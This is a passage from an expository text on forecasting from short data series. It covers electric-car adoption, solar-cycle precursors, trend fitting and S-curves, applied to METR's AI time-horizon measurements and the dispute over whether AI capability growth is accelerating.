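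Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, tried this approach on privately owned electric cars in Germany. From earlier products, they estimated b at about 0.25, with a 95% range from 0.05 to 0.68. Before any sales data are available, that range leaves the timing of peak sales very uncertain. If a has its typical value of 0.003, sales would peak after 17 years at the middle value of b, 8 years at the top of the range and 52 years at the bottom.

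They then updated these values with quarterly registrations from July 2020 to January 2026. The forecast intervals narrowed substantially, and the expected peak in new adoption moved to around 2056. A second set of earlier products, fewer but more similar to electric cars, gave a different initial forecast but nearly the same updated one. A fit that used only the German data and ignored the uncertainty in a and b gave intervals that were far too narrow and shifted drastically as new data came in.

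The sales data were still too early to show the size of the market, so Maier and Scherer fixed it at 41 million cars. They warn that an unusual final observation can strongly affect the forecast until more data arrive. The pooled forecast's stated uncertainty was clearly more realistic, but its accuracy is uncertain because it extends 14 years ahead.

### A precursor with four cycles behind it

Solar physicists have forecast from an early sign and a handful of past cases for almost 50 years. The number of sunspots rises and falls over about 11 years, and strong cycles bring more of the solar storms that damage satellites and power grids. In 1978 Schatten and colleagues suggested that the strength of the magnetic field near the Sun's poles, measured when sunspots are fewest, could predict the size of the next cycle.

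This makes physical sense because different latitudes of the Sun rotate at different speeds, which winds the polar field into a stronger field inside the Sun. Parts of that field later rise to the surface as sunspots. The polar field at the minimum is therefore the source of the sunspots in a cycle that peaks five or six years later.

The statistical support for the relation is much weaker, and without the physics there would be little reason to trust it. Karak (2026) notes in *Solar Cycle Prediction* that direct measurements of the polar field cover only the last four cycles. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Indirect records, such as counts of bright patches near the poles, extend the series back to cycle 15, but they are irregular and not very accurate, and forecasts based on them are far off for some past cycles.

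The precursor is also informative only for part of the cycle. The polar field reverses near the sunspot maximum. Sunspot regions from roughly the first half of a cycle cancel the old field, and only the later ones build the new field. Kumar and colleagues found in *The polar precursor method for solar cycle prediction* (2021) that the field becomes a usable predictor about four years after it reverses, two to three years before the minimum and about seven before the next peak. The same group later reported in *Physical link of the polar field build-up with the Waldmeier effect* (2022) that how fast the new field grows gives an indication up to nine years before the peak. Karak considers forecasts made before the previous cycle's maximum meaningless.

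Forecasters published about 100 predictions for solar cycle 24, ranging from below 50 sunspots at the peak to 260. Together they pointed to a strong cycle, but the peak was only 113, the weakest in a century. Svalgaard (2020) points out in *Prediction of Solar Cycle 25* that predictions based on the sun's polar magnetic field did noticeably better.

Petrovay's 2019 review *Solar cycle prediction* found much less disagreement about cycle 25 than before, with the great majority of forecasts within 20% of cycle 24's peak. Cycle 25 peaked at 161, 42% higher than cycle 24. The official consensus forecast of the US agencies NOAA and NASA had been 113 ± 18, according to *Forecasting the solar cycle using variational data assimilation* (2025). Svalgaard predicted 128 ± 10 from the polar field, and Kumar and colleagues predicted 137 ± 23 from its growth. Both correctly predicted a stronger cycle,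 and their errors were between a third and a half smaller than the error from predicting a repeat of cycle 24. But Svalgaard's error was more than three times his stated uncertainty.

Three years into the cycle, *Solar Cycle Precursors and the Outlook for Cycle 25* (2023) used three precursors and a curve fitted to the sunspots so far to predict a peak sunspot number of 134 ± 8. It also concluded that solar cycles could now be predicted more reliably, because models had predicted the magnetic precursors years ahead and the precursors matched the size that cycle 25 seemed to have. But the cycle had not yet peaked, and it grew well beyond that size. NOAA's forecasting center raised its estimate to 153 ± 8 in October 2023, when the cycle was already most of the way to its peak. Karak's review of more than 130 forecasts for cycle 25 found that they tended to approach the true value only after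 2022, once the cycle was clearly growing.

A recent disagreement shows how easily forecasters can read a precursor too early. In December 2025, *Prediction of the Solar Polar Fields in 2026* forecast that the northern polar field would become exceptionally weak in 2026, which raised concerns about the strength of cycle 26. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replied in *The recent anomalously weak polar field does not imply a weak field* that the weakness is temporary. They traced it to large sunspot regions at fairly high latitudes, which raise and then lower the polar field but have little effect on its final strength. In their 100 simulations of the rest of the cycle, each with a different random set of new sunspot regions, the field at the next minimum was on average about twice as strong as at the last one. They forecast 158 ± 45 for cycle 26, a range that includes both a repeat of the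 weak cycle 24 and a cycle much stronger than the present one. The minimum that will test the polar-field forecast is still years away.

### From the Sun to AI

AI forecasters face the same timing problem as solar forecasters. An indicator can be a good precursor at one stage and useless at another, so a forecaster should decide in advance when to read it. For instance, a developer may release a cheaper, weaker model between two frontier models, and its lower scores would predict nothing about the next frontier model. AI precursors also need a mechanism. With four past cases, the solar precursor would be hard to believe without the physics, and most proposed AI precursors have neither a known mechanism nor that many past cases. Induction in small models is an exception, but even there Howe's first alarm went off in models that could never acquire the ability.

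Astronomers have numbered 25 solar cycles, all driven by the same process, and they know roughly when the next minimum will come. AI has no known recurring cycle, so forecasters have no natural time to measure a precursor and no earlier peaks to compare it with.

The life of a benchmark, from scores near zero to saturation, is the closest thing AI has to a repeated cycle. A forecaster could record the best score on each benchmark six months after its release and test how well that score predicts the time until models solve half the problems. That would provide dozens of cases instead of four, but many would overlap. If the same five models brought 20 benchmarks past the halfway point, the forecaster would have closer to five independent cases than to 20.

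## Fitting a first trend to a handful of points

Once a new indicator has five or six comparable results, a forecaster can estimate its rate of change directly. The estimate will be rough, and most of the work is in determining how uncertain it is.

The first step is to take logarithms, because exponential growth then becomes a straight line. Base 2 is convenient, since one unit is one doubling. The forecaster fits the line that minimizes the squared vertical distances to the points, and its slope is the number of doublings a year. The slope's standard error is

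s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is each model's release date, t̄ is the average date, and s is the typical distance of the points from the line (the square root of the sum of squared distances divided by n − 2). A 95% interval extends c standard errors either side of the slope. For six points c is 2.78, for twelve it is 2.23, and for a very long series it is 1.96.

This example uses invented data. The points are evenly spaced and scatter around the line by 0.5 doublings, and the estimated doubling time is four months, or three doublings a year. The last row assumes that the milestone is four doublings away, as a one-month horizon (160 working hours) is from a 10-hour horizon.

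| | Six points over one year | Twelve points over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the slope | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Doublings a year, 95% interval | 3 ± 1.66 | 3 ± 0.51 |
| Doubling time | 2.6 to 9.0 months | 3.4 to 4.8 months |
| Wait for four more doublings | 10 to 36 months | 14 to 19 months |

A seven-month doubling time is 1.71 doublings a year, a rate that the twelve points rule out but the six don't. A scatter of 0.5 doublings is realistic because METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. That is one doubling, or two standard errors of 0.5 doublings each.

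Most of the improvement comes from the extra time. Twelve points within one year would give 3 ± 1.02, while six points spread over two years would give 3 ± 0.83. So five releases in one month improve the estimate of the rate less than one release half a year later.

The evidence also builds gradually. Suppose the true doubling time is four months and a new result arrives every 2.4 months, as in the six-point series. The chance that the interval excludes a seven-month doubling time is about 38% with six points, 59% with seven, 79% with eight and 92% with nine. Going from six points to nine takes a little over seven months, and the frontier almost doubles twice in that time.

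A line can fit the points closely and still have a very uncertain slope. People often judge a fit by R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. In the invented example, R² rises only from 0.86 with six points to 0.94 with twelve, while the interval narrows by a factor of three. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. It finds a doubling time of 373 days with an R² of 0.84, but the 95% interval runs from 167 to 691 days.

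The last step is to refit the line with each point removed in turn. If the last of the six points lies half a doubling above the line, removing it lowers the slope from 3 doublings a year to 2.25 and lengthens the doubling time from 4 months to 5.3. Removing a point equally far from the line near the middle of the year changes the slope by less than 0.1. With twelve points over two years, removing a last point that is equally far above the line lowers the slope only to 2.85. The newest model therefore has the most influence on a short trend, and its score is often the least certain.

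The oldest models influence the trend as much as the newest. When *Think Fast* includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, the doubling time depends on the minimum horizon that the analyst assigns to very weak models. Leaving out those two models nearly removes that dependence. METR's main trend is less sensitive, and METR notes that its slope is about the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

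METR's original 2025 report noted that the doubling time might have shortened to between three and five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Results from 2025 later agreed with the estimate. Still, if the six points scattered as much as the invented ones, nobody could have ruled out the old pace at the time.

### Farmer and Lafond's error law

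Fitting a line treats each deviation as temporary, so that an unusually strong model has no effect on the next one. Some deviations are like that, especially measurement errors. But if a developer finds a better training method, later models usually keep the gain. *How predictable is technological progress?* therefore uses a *random walk with drift*:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, μ is the average change per step (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock shifts all later values.

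To forecast τ steps ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds τ times the average of the last m changes. That average is the latest value minus the value m steps earlier, divided by m, so the points in between don't affect the slope.

The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. The next τ steps bring new shocks, with a total variance of K²τ. The estimated drift is also off, with a variance of K²/m, and forecasting τ steps ahead multiplies that error by τ. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

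K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is 2 for five changes and 1.1 for 24. With three or fewer changes, the expected squared error isn't finite.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best model has a 10-hour horizon and the frontier gains half a doubling every two months on average, with shocks of a quarter of a doubling. After 16 months, or eight steps, the central forecast is 160 hours, just short of one working month.

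| Length of history | Past changes (m) | Share of variance from the unknown rate | 95% interval for the horizon in 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 | 57% | 23 to 1,100 hours |
| Two years | 12 | 40% | 40 to 640 hours |
| Four years | 24 | 25% | 50 to 520 hours |
| Rate known exactly | – | 0% | 61 to 420 hours |

The forecast doesn't suddenly become dependable at any row. The second year of data narrows the interval more than the third and fourth together, and even perfect knowledge of the rate leaves a sevenfold range. The error from not knowing the rate equals the error from future shocks when m equals τ, that is, when the history is as long as the forecast. With a shorter history, most of the variance comes from not knowing the rate, and more data can still reduce it a good deal. With a much longer history, most of it comes from future shocks.

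In real cost data, a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by carrying a fraction θ of each shock over into the next step, which replaces τ + τ²/m with

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

They chose θ = 0.63 because it best matched the errors they observed. This widens the intervals in the table by about a third, measured in doublings, so the two-year row becomes 25 to 1,000 hours. The correction is approximate and works poorly when m is small, so for short histories they simulated the errors instead.

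To test this, they made forecasts from every possible year in the cost records of 53 technologies, each time using only the previous six years of data, which give five yearly changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but without the correction for correlated shocks, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones. Errors also shrank roughly as expected as the history used for each forecast grew from 4 changes to 16.

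This strongly supports the general pattern, but the test somewhat favored extrapolation. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster partway through one of those records couldn't have known to leave it out. The researchers also chose θ using the same errors it was meant to explain, and averaging the separate estimates for each technology gave only 0.25. For horizons beyond 11 years, there were signs that progress was slower than forecast.

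Even a long record leaves some doubt. Solar panel prices had fallen by an average of about 10% a year over 33 years of data, but in 2015 the method still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

How well the law applies to AI is uncertain. Faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, and by that pattern, the shocks in the invented example are much too small. But none of the 53 technologies improved nearly as fast as the time horizon has. The fastest, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months. Measurement error is another problem. Overestimating one model's time horizon makes the next gain look too small, and a random walk treats both errors as real changes. With METR's data, a forecaster could reasonably calculate both kinds of interval and use the wider one.

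### Why twelve models are fewer than twelve observations

The slope's standard error assumes that each point deviates from the line independently. That is probably untrue of models built on one another, because a developer whose latest model is above the trend will often start the next one from the same data and methods.

If half of each model's deviation from the trend carries over to the next model, the margin for the twelve-point series rises from 0.51 to about 0.73 doublings a year. The twelve models then determine the slope no better than four or five independent ones spread over the same two years. The usual calculation misses this because neighboring points that deviate in the same direction look like a smooth trend. Removing one model at a time doesn't help much either, because related models stay in the fit, so a better check is to remove all of one developer's models at once.

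METR's horizon estimates for all 26 models also rest on the same 228 tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian note. An error that raises every horizon equally doesn't change the slope, so METR considers comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the individual estimates. Errors that affect only some task lengths are more serious. Few of the long tasks have measured human times, so a systematic mistake in their estimated lengths would distort the horizons of the newest models but not those of older ones. METR credits its researcher Tom Cunningham with pointing out that such a mistake could give a false picture of how much progress sped up in 2025.

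Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, which has a similar effect. They suggest that going from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one may be quite a small improvement, although it counts as almost two doublings. A short series that begins in that stretch and ends above it will therefore be too steep at the start.

A few tasks can determine where a point lies. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours. METR's fitted curve still gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, because the model solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. If the next few models all learn to solve those tasks, their horizons will all rise, and several points on the chart will agree because of the same few tasks.

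Published intervals cover only part of the uncertainty in a fitted trend. For models released since 2023, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. That interval comes from resampling tasks and runs, so it shows how much the estimate might change with different tasks, but not how much it might change if developers had released different models. The standard error from a fitted line covers the variation due to which models were released, but misses errors that all the models share.

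*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a quite different statistical model to METR's data and gets a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. This reanalysis is a useful check on METR's arithmetic, but it adds no observations because it uses the same tasks and runs. Its author also warns that the interval is too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

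METR and Epoch AI usually fit their trends to record-setting models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model. This is sensible if the question is about the frontier. In January 2026, METR had 14 models on its new suite, and 11 of them had set records. Fitting only these models also selects for luck, because a model with a luckily high score is more likely to set a record and be included. The included points therefore scatter less than the measurements as a whole.

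Keeping only record scores can also make the slope too steep. One model's score has an expected error of zero, but if a forecaster tests five equally capable models, each with a standard error of half a doubling, the best score will be too high by 0.58 doublings on average. If the number of models tested rose from one to five during a year, measurement error alone could therefore add more than half a doubling to that year's apparent growth.

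Epoch AI checks for such effects by preparing each dataset in four ways. One version uses only record-setting models, while another uses all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turn the records into daily values, and one of these is designed to keep a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. In Epoch AI's April 2026 study of four indicators, the broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

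### Comparing the remedies

A forecaster with a short series can keep the fitted slope, replace it with an older one, or choose something in between. The table applies the main options to the invented six-point series, with four doublings to go:

| Method | Doublings in the next 16 months | Months until four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 4.0 | 16 |
| Shrinkage toward the old pace | 3.4 | 19 |
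| Old seven-month pace | 2.3 | 28 |
| Damped trend (φ = 0.9) | 2.6 | 42 |
| No change | 0 | never |

A fitted trend is worth using only if it beats the no-change forecast. Under the random walk, the no-change forecast has an expected squared error of K²τ + μ²τ², so the fitted trend is more accurate on average whenever μ² is larger than K²/m. For something that grows as fast as the time horizon, this happens almost immediately. The old pace is a harder benchmark. A newly fitted slope beats it, on average, if the true change in pace is larger than the new slope's standard error.

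In the six-point series, the new and old slopes differ by 1.29 doublings a year and the standard error is 0.60. The new slope is probably the better basis for a forecast, even though the data can't rule out the old one. A forecaster who waits until they can will probably be using the worse forecast in the meantime.

*Shrinkage* moves the new slope toward an earlier estimate, and moves it further when the new data are weaker. It uses the same weights as pooling across technologies. The table assumes that changes in pace have a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings a year, which gives the six points a weight of 64% and a combined doubling time of 4.7 months. The twelve-point series gets a weight of 92%, for a combined doubling time of 4.1 months.

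How well shrinkage works depends on the rate it shrinks toward. Cotra's January forecast stayed close to the 2019–2025 pace and soon looked much too low. The improvement rates of ordinary technologies would be even worse to shrink toward, because they range from 3.1% to 65% a year in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018).

A *damped trend* assumes that growth will slow. If b is the latest change per step, the forecast h steps ahead adds

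b × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

to the current level, where φ is between 0 and 1. Forecasters adopted the method after a large forecasting competition in 1982, in which straight lines extended indefinitely often went too far. It has done so well since then that *Damped trend Modelling* describes it as a reasonable benchmark for other methods, while admitting that there was still no compelling explanation for its success.

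For the one-month question, the forecast depends almost entirely on the damping parameter φ. Forecasters usually keep it between 0.8 and 0.98, according to the textbook chapter *7.2 Trend methods*. With two-month steps of half a doubling, the milestone is 18 months away at φ = 0.98 and 42 months away at φ = 0.9. At φ = 0.8, total growth is limited to two doublings, so a 10-hour horizon never gets past 40 hours. Gardner (2015) recommends choosing the damping by an objective procedure instead of by judgment, but six points barely determine a slope, so they can't also show how fast it will flatten. METR reports no sign of a slowdown in its data so far. Damping is therefore more useful for testing how much a forecast depends on continued growth than for producing the main forecast.

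Forecasters can compare these methods with a *rolling-origin backtest*, in which they fit each method to the earliest points, forecast the later ones, add one point to the fit, and repeat. Epoch AI starts with at least four or five points and mainly scores forecasts up to six months ahead. It then checks whether removing any single observation would change which method did best. If the best method changes in at least 5% of cases, Epoch keeps both methods on its list of the best.

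A short series allows very few backtests. If the first fit uses four points, a six-point series allows only three forecasts of later points. A twelve-point series allows 36, but they overlap heavily, and one surprising model can make many of them wrong at once. A forecaster with six points should therefore choose a method by backtesting it on older indicators, using the scores available at the time rather than later revisions.

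Forecasters can also average several methods. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, report that combinations have performed well and that simple methods are less likely than complex ones to fit noise. But combining helps most when the methods make different errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product had been made. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction by a similar amount, so averaging them would have cancelled little of the error. Averaging two extrapolations of the same METR results would probably cancel even less.

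## Choosing a curve the data cannot choose

Even if a forecaster knows the current doubling time exactly, the date of a one-month (167-hour) horizon still depends on whether the doubling time stays the same, shortens or lengthens, and on whether the horizon has a ceiling below one month. Even very accurate early measurements rarely settle these questions.

### Why an S-curve starts out as an exponential

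An *S-curve*, or sigmoid, rises faster and faster until a turning point, then flattens toward a ceiling. The most common kind is the logistic curve, in which the growth of a quantity y depends on its current size and on how much room is left below the ceiling L:

growth per unit of time = k × y × (1 − y/L)

When y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly k × y. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so the early part of a logistic curve is almost exactly an exponential with rate k.

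The full solution is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the turning point, at which y is half of L. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and y is approximately (L × e^(−k × t₀)) × e^(k × t). Early data can therefore determine k and the product in the first bracket, but not L and t₀ separately. If the ceiling were twice as high and the turning point came one doubling time later, the early curve would look the same.

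A logistic curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential it started on, and at 25% of its ceiling it is 25% below. Suppose the best model has a 10-hour horizon and the ceiling is 100 hours. No model would ever reach a one-month horizon, but today's horizon would be only 10% shorter than it would be without a ceiling. That difference is much smaller than METR's usual error for a single model, which is a factor of two in each direction. Even at a 25-hour horizon, the shortfall would be about 0.4 doublings, still less than that error.

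If the curve is known to be logistic, three perfect measurements are enough to find k, L and t₀. The ceiling is then *identifiable*, meaning the data could in principle determine it. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show how much this depends on knowing the formula. They replace the bracket in the growth equation with 2 − 2y/L or 1, whichever is smaller, so growth is exactly exponential until y reaches half the ceiling and then slows. They plot such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Any two of them coincide until the one with the lower ceiling reaches half of it, so even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point could not distinguish them. A forecaster who fitted an ordinary logistic curve to those measurements would still get a ceiling, but it would come from the choice of formula.

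Real processes can behave like this when the early data come from an unusual group. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which 10% of people differ from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Two outbreaks with quite different values for both groups had the same case counts for 18 days and then diverged strongly. In AI, the unusual group might be skills that respond well to current training methods. Fast progress on those skills would be little help in predicting when progress on the others will begin.

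### Ceilings that come out too early and too low

In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve as new cases arrived. The estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling tend toward twice the current level, which is the same error, since a logistic curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling. Someone who refits the curve every month may therefore conclude each time that growth has just begun to slow.

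Forecasts of oil production have had this problem for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasts predicted that the peak would come soon, but production kept rising. Some of them used other methods, so S-curves don't explain all of the misses. In July 2020, researchers used a logistic model to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

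Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the uncertainty in S-curve fits by fitting about 35,000 curves to simulated data. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives a rule of thumb from this work. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. AI forecasters can't meet either condition, because the turning point has already arrived once the data cover half the curve, and estimates of time horizons have errors far larger than 10%. The rule also assumes that the process is logistic.

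In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) warns that fitting programs are generally biased toward a low ceiling and that noisy data make the bias worse. To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound. This works if the limits on growth strengthen as the quantity increases. If they are strongest near the start, the estimate is more likely to be too high. Outside knowledge of the growth rate also helps. In 500 trials with five noisy points each and a true ceiling of 1, the average estimate was 0.88 when the rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But the test was somewhat easy, because the allowed ceilings ran from 0 to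 2, so a method that ignored the data would have averaged 1.

S-curves don't seem to forecast better than simpler methods either. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) used them to predict the number of research papers in various technical fields, a measure of activity rather than of how well a technology works. The S-curves' errors were mostly similar to those of ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends a series from its own recent values and forecast errors. But for a minority of emerging technologies, where early forecasts are most useful, the S-curves' errors were about a hundred times larger.

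In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fit puts the turning point at June 6, 2025, and they conclude that a plateau soon is at least plausible. But such a fit tends to put the turning point shortly before the end of the data even if growth isn't slowing. The fit also minimizes squared errors in minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons largely determine it.

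The best horizons around June 2025 were between one and a half and two hours, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in Ge and colleagues' data, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same suite, so their curve was out of date before the paper appeared in February 2026. Still, they say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

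They also propose a mechanism that could still be right even though this curve failed. In their second model, the horizon is the product of two abilities, that of the basic language model and the reasoning it learns in later training, and each follows its own S-curve. The fit puts the first curve's turning point in November 2024 and the second's in June 2026.

They prove that a product of several such S-curves, spaced evenly in time, first grows exponentially, then slows as one component after another levels off, and finally goes flat. With five components, growth starts at about five times the rate of a single component, then falls to four times, then three. Steady exponential growth therefore requires a new component to take off each time an old one levels off. On this view, extending METR's trend assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving as often as they have so far. In its November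 2026 update, METR still found exponential growth on tasks with checkable answers, though a plateau could come well after a turning point in June.

### Several curves through METR's data

METR fits an exponential, partly because it matched the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the left side of an S-curve is fitted. This is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling but weaker evidence that no ceiling exists, since a ceiling at ten times the current level would hardly show in the data yet.

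Over a shorter period, even the advantage over accelerating curves disappears. The Bayesian reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates an ability score for each model from the tasks it solves. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially. The reanalysis fits that line and three alternatives: a quadratic curve that accelerates, a power law that can bend either way, and a saturating S-curve. It then compares how well they predict results left out of the fit. The scores differ by at most about six points, which the author treats as a tie, but the forecasts are quite different:

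| Ability over time | One-month horizon: mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
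| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic dates are 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon, so the choice of curve matters more for distant milestones. Each interval also assumes its curve is correct, so someone who gave only the linear forecast would report a 14-month range and leave out most of the quadratic range.

The one-month dates seem too late for a milestone of 167 working hours. The best models had horizons of about five hours at the end of 2025. At the linear fit's doubling time of 4.3 months, the five doublings needed to reach 167 hours would end in the autumn of 2027. The dates are most likely later because the reanalysis counts a month as about 730 clock hours, which adds 2.1 doublings. If so, its linear date for 167 hours would be around December 2027, and its quadratic date around May.

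The data end with GPT-5.2, which dates the analysis to about February 2026. METR has since measured Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and introduced a new suite. These results should improve the estimate of the current level, but they probably can't determine the curve's shape. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to include all four curves.

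Whether growth appears to speed up or slow down also depends on which curves the analyst allows. Within the power-law family, the data favored acceleration and gave no support to slowing growth, but the saturating curve, which does slow, fit about as well. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the range assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it. A commenter from METR suggested that records going back to 2019 might separate the curves better. When the author added them, the curves' scores differed by only about three points, and a kink in the trend made every smooth curve fit somewhat poorly.

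Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises unevenly with task length, so the curve's shape also depends on the units. If AI ability rose at a constant rate, the horizon would grow faster where longer tasks were only slightly harder, and slower where they were much harder. A bend in the horizon could therefore come from the tasks, with no change in the pace of AI progress. Their data contain no month-long tasks, so the data can't show how steeply difficulty rises at the milestone.

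### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, came with a forecast that relied partly on acceleration. The forecasters gave a weight of about 45% to a curve in which each doubling of the 80% horizon is 10% easier than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, and each later one takes a fraction d of the previous time, then n doublings take

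T × (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

As n grows, the total approaches T/(1 − d). With the central values of T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. This calculation does not account for AI speeding up research.

The computational physicist titotal (2025) objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that this date doesn't depend on the current horizon. A model starting with a 15-nanosecond horizon would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one starting with a 15-minute horizon. The forecasters' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which gives their views as of early December 2025, argues that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so a forecaster who assumes a weaker starting point should also assume a longer first doubling. That seems right, but the date is still very sensitive to d. Raising d from 0.9 to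 0.92, a value the forecasters later preferred, delays an infinite horizon from 45 months to 56.

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's early results, each with three adjustable values. The difference in fit was negligible. One curve gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, titotal thought METR was right not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential.

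The forecasters rely mainly on two arguments about mechanism. In the first, an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be too long for it. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

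titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The forecasters answer that they define the horizon relative to people, so an infinite one only requires the AI to complete every task that people can. Their original forecast had itself raised a different problem: METR requires a fixed success rate, and the horizon stays finite as long as success keeps falling with task length. In their later reply, they address this by imagining human programmers sped up 100 times. If a person succeeds on a long task once in 50 attempts, and the faster programmers can make 100 independent attempts and recognize a success, they succeed 87% of the time. So a sufficiently fast AI might stay above 80% at every length. But attempts by one system tend to fail for the same reasons, and it may be hard to recognize success on a year-long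 project. Even if the argument holds, it shows only that growth must accelerate eventually, not that it has started to.

The second argument is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, while short ones depend more on specialized knowledge. A model that learns to plan a one-year project may therefore need little more to handle a two-year one. If so, the difficulty curve flattens for long tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found it does between 2 and 30 minutes. titotal suspects the opposite, because models have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from, and an amateur with tutorials can do some week-long jobs but not year-long ones. Neither side has measurements of tasks that long.

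The forecast had cited shorter delays between training a model and releasing it as evidence of acceleration. titotal pointed out that shrinking delays make progress look faster than it is, and one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, agreed to remove the argument. Both sides also agree that the faster growth since 2024 is weak evidence of acceleration, since it could be temporary or the start of a new, steady pace. The forecasters corrected several other errors and moved their dates later, but they now think acceleration deserved more weight than 45%.

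In August 2025, *tdko's shortform* compared GPT-5 with an accelerating curve published alongside *AI 2027*. The curve showed an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. METR later estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at roughly 40 minutes. These results are strong evidence against the published curve, but a curve that accelerates later or more gently would still fit them.

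Defining the time horizon differently would strengthen the case for acceleration. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI success rates with human ones at each task length, since people also fail more often on long tasks. It finds more support on that measure for the horizon becoming infinite at a finite date, but not much yet on METR's own measure, which the one-month question uses.

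For that question, the dispute matters fairly little. Lifland's own intuition is that acceleration becomes substantial when horizons are somewhere between weeks and months long, so much of its effect would come after the milestone. Suppose the horizon is 10 hours and the doubling time is four months. If growth accelerates from today, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches one month after 14 months, compared with 16 under steady growth.

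### Weighting the curves

titotal ends with six curves that arguably fit METR's early results, with dates for superhuman coding that range from within a year to never. The forecasters liked that part of the critique. A forecaster can accept that the data leave several curves open and still give a useful answer, by stating the curves, giving each a weight with a reason, and showing the date under each one.

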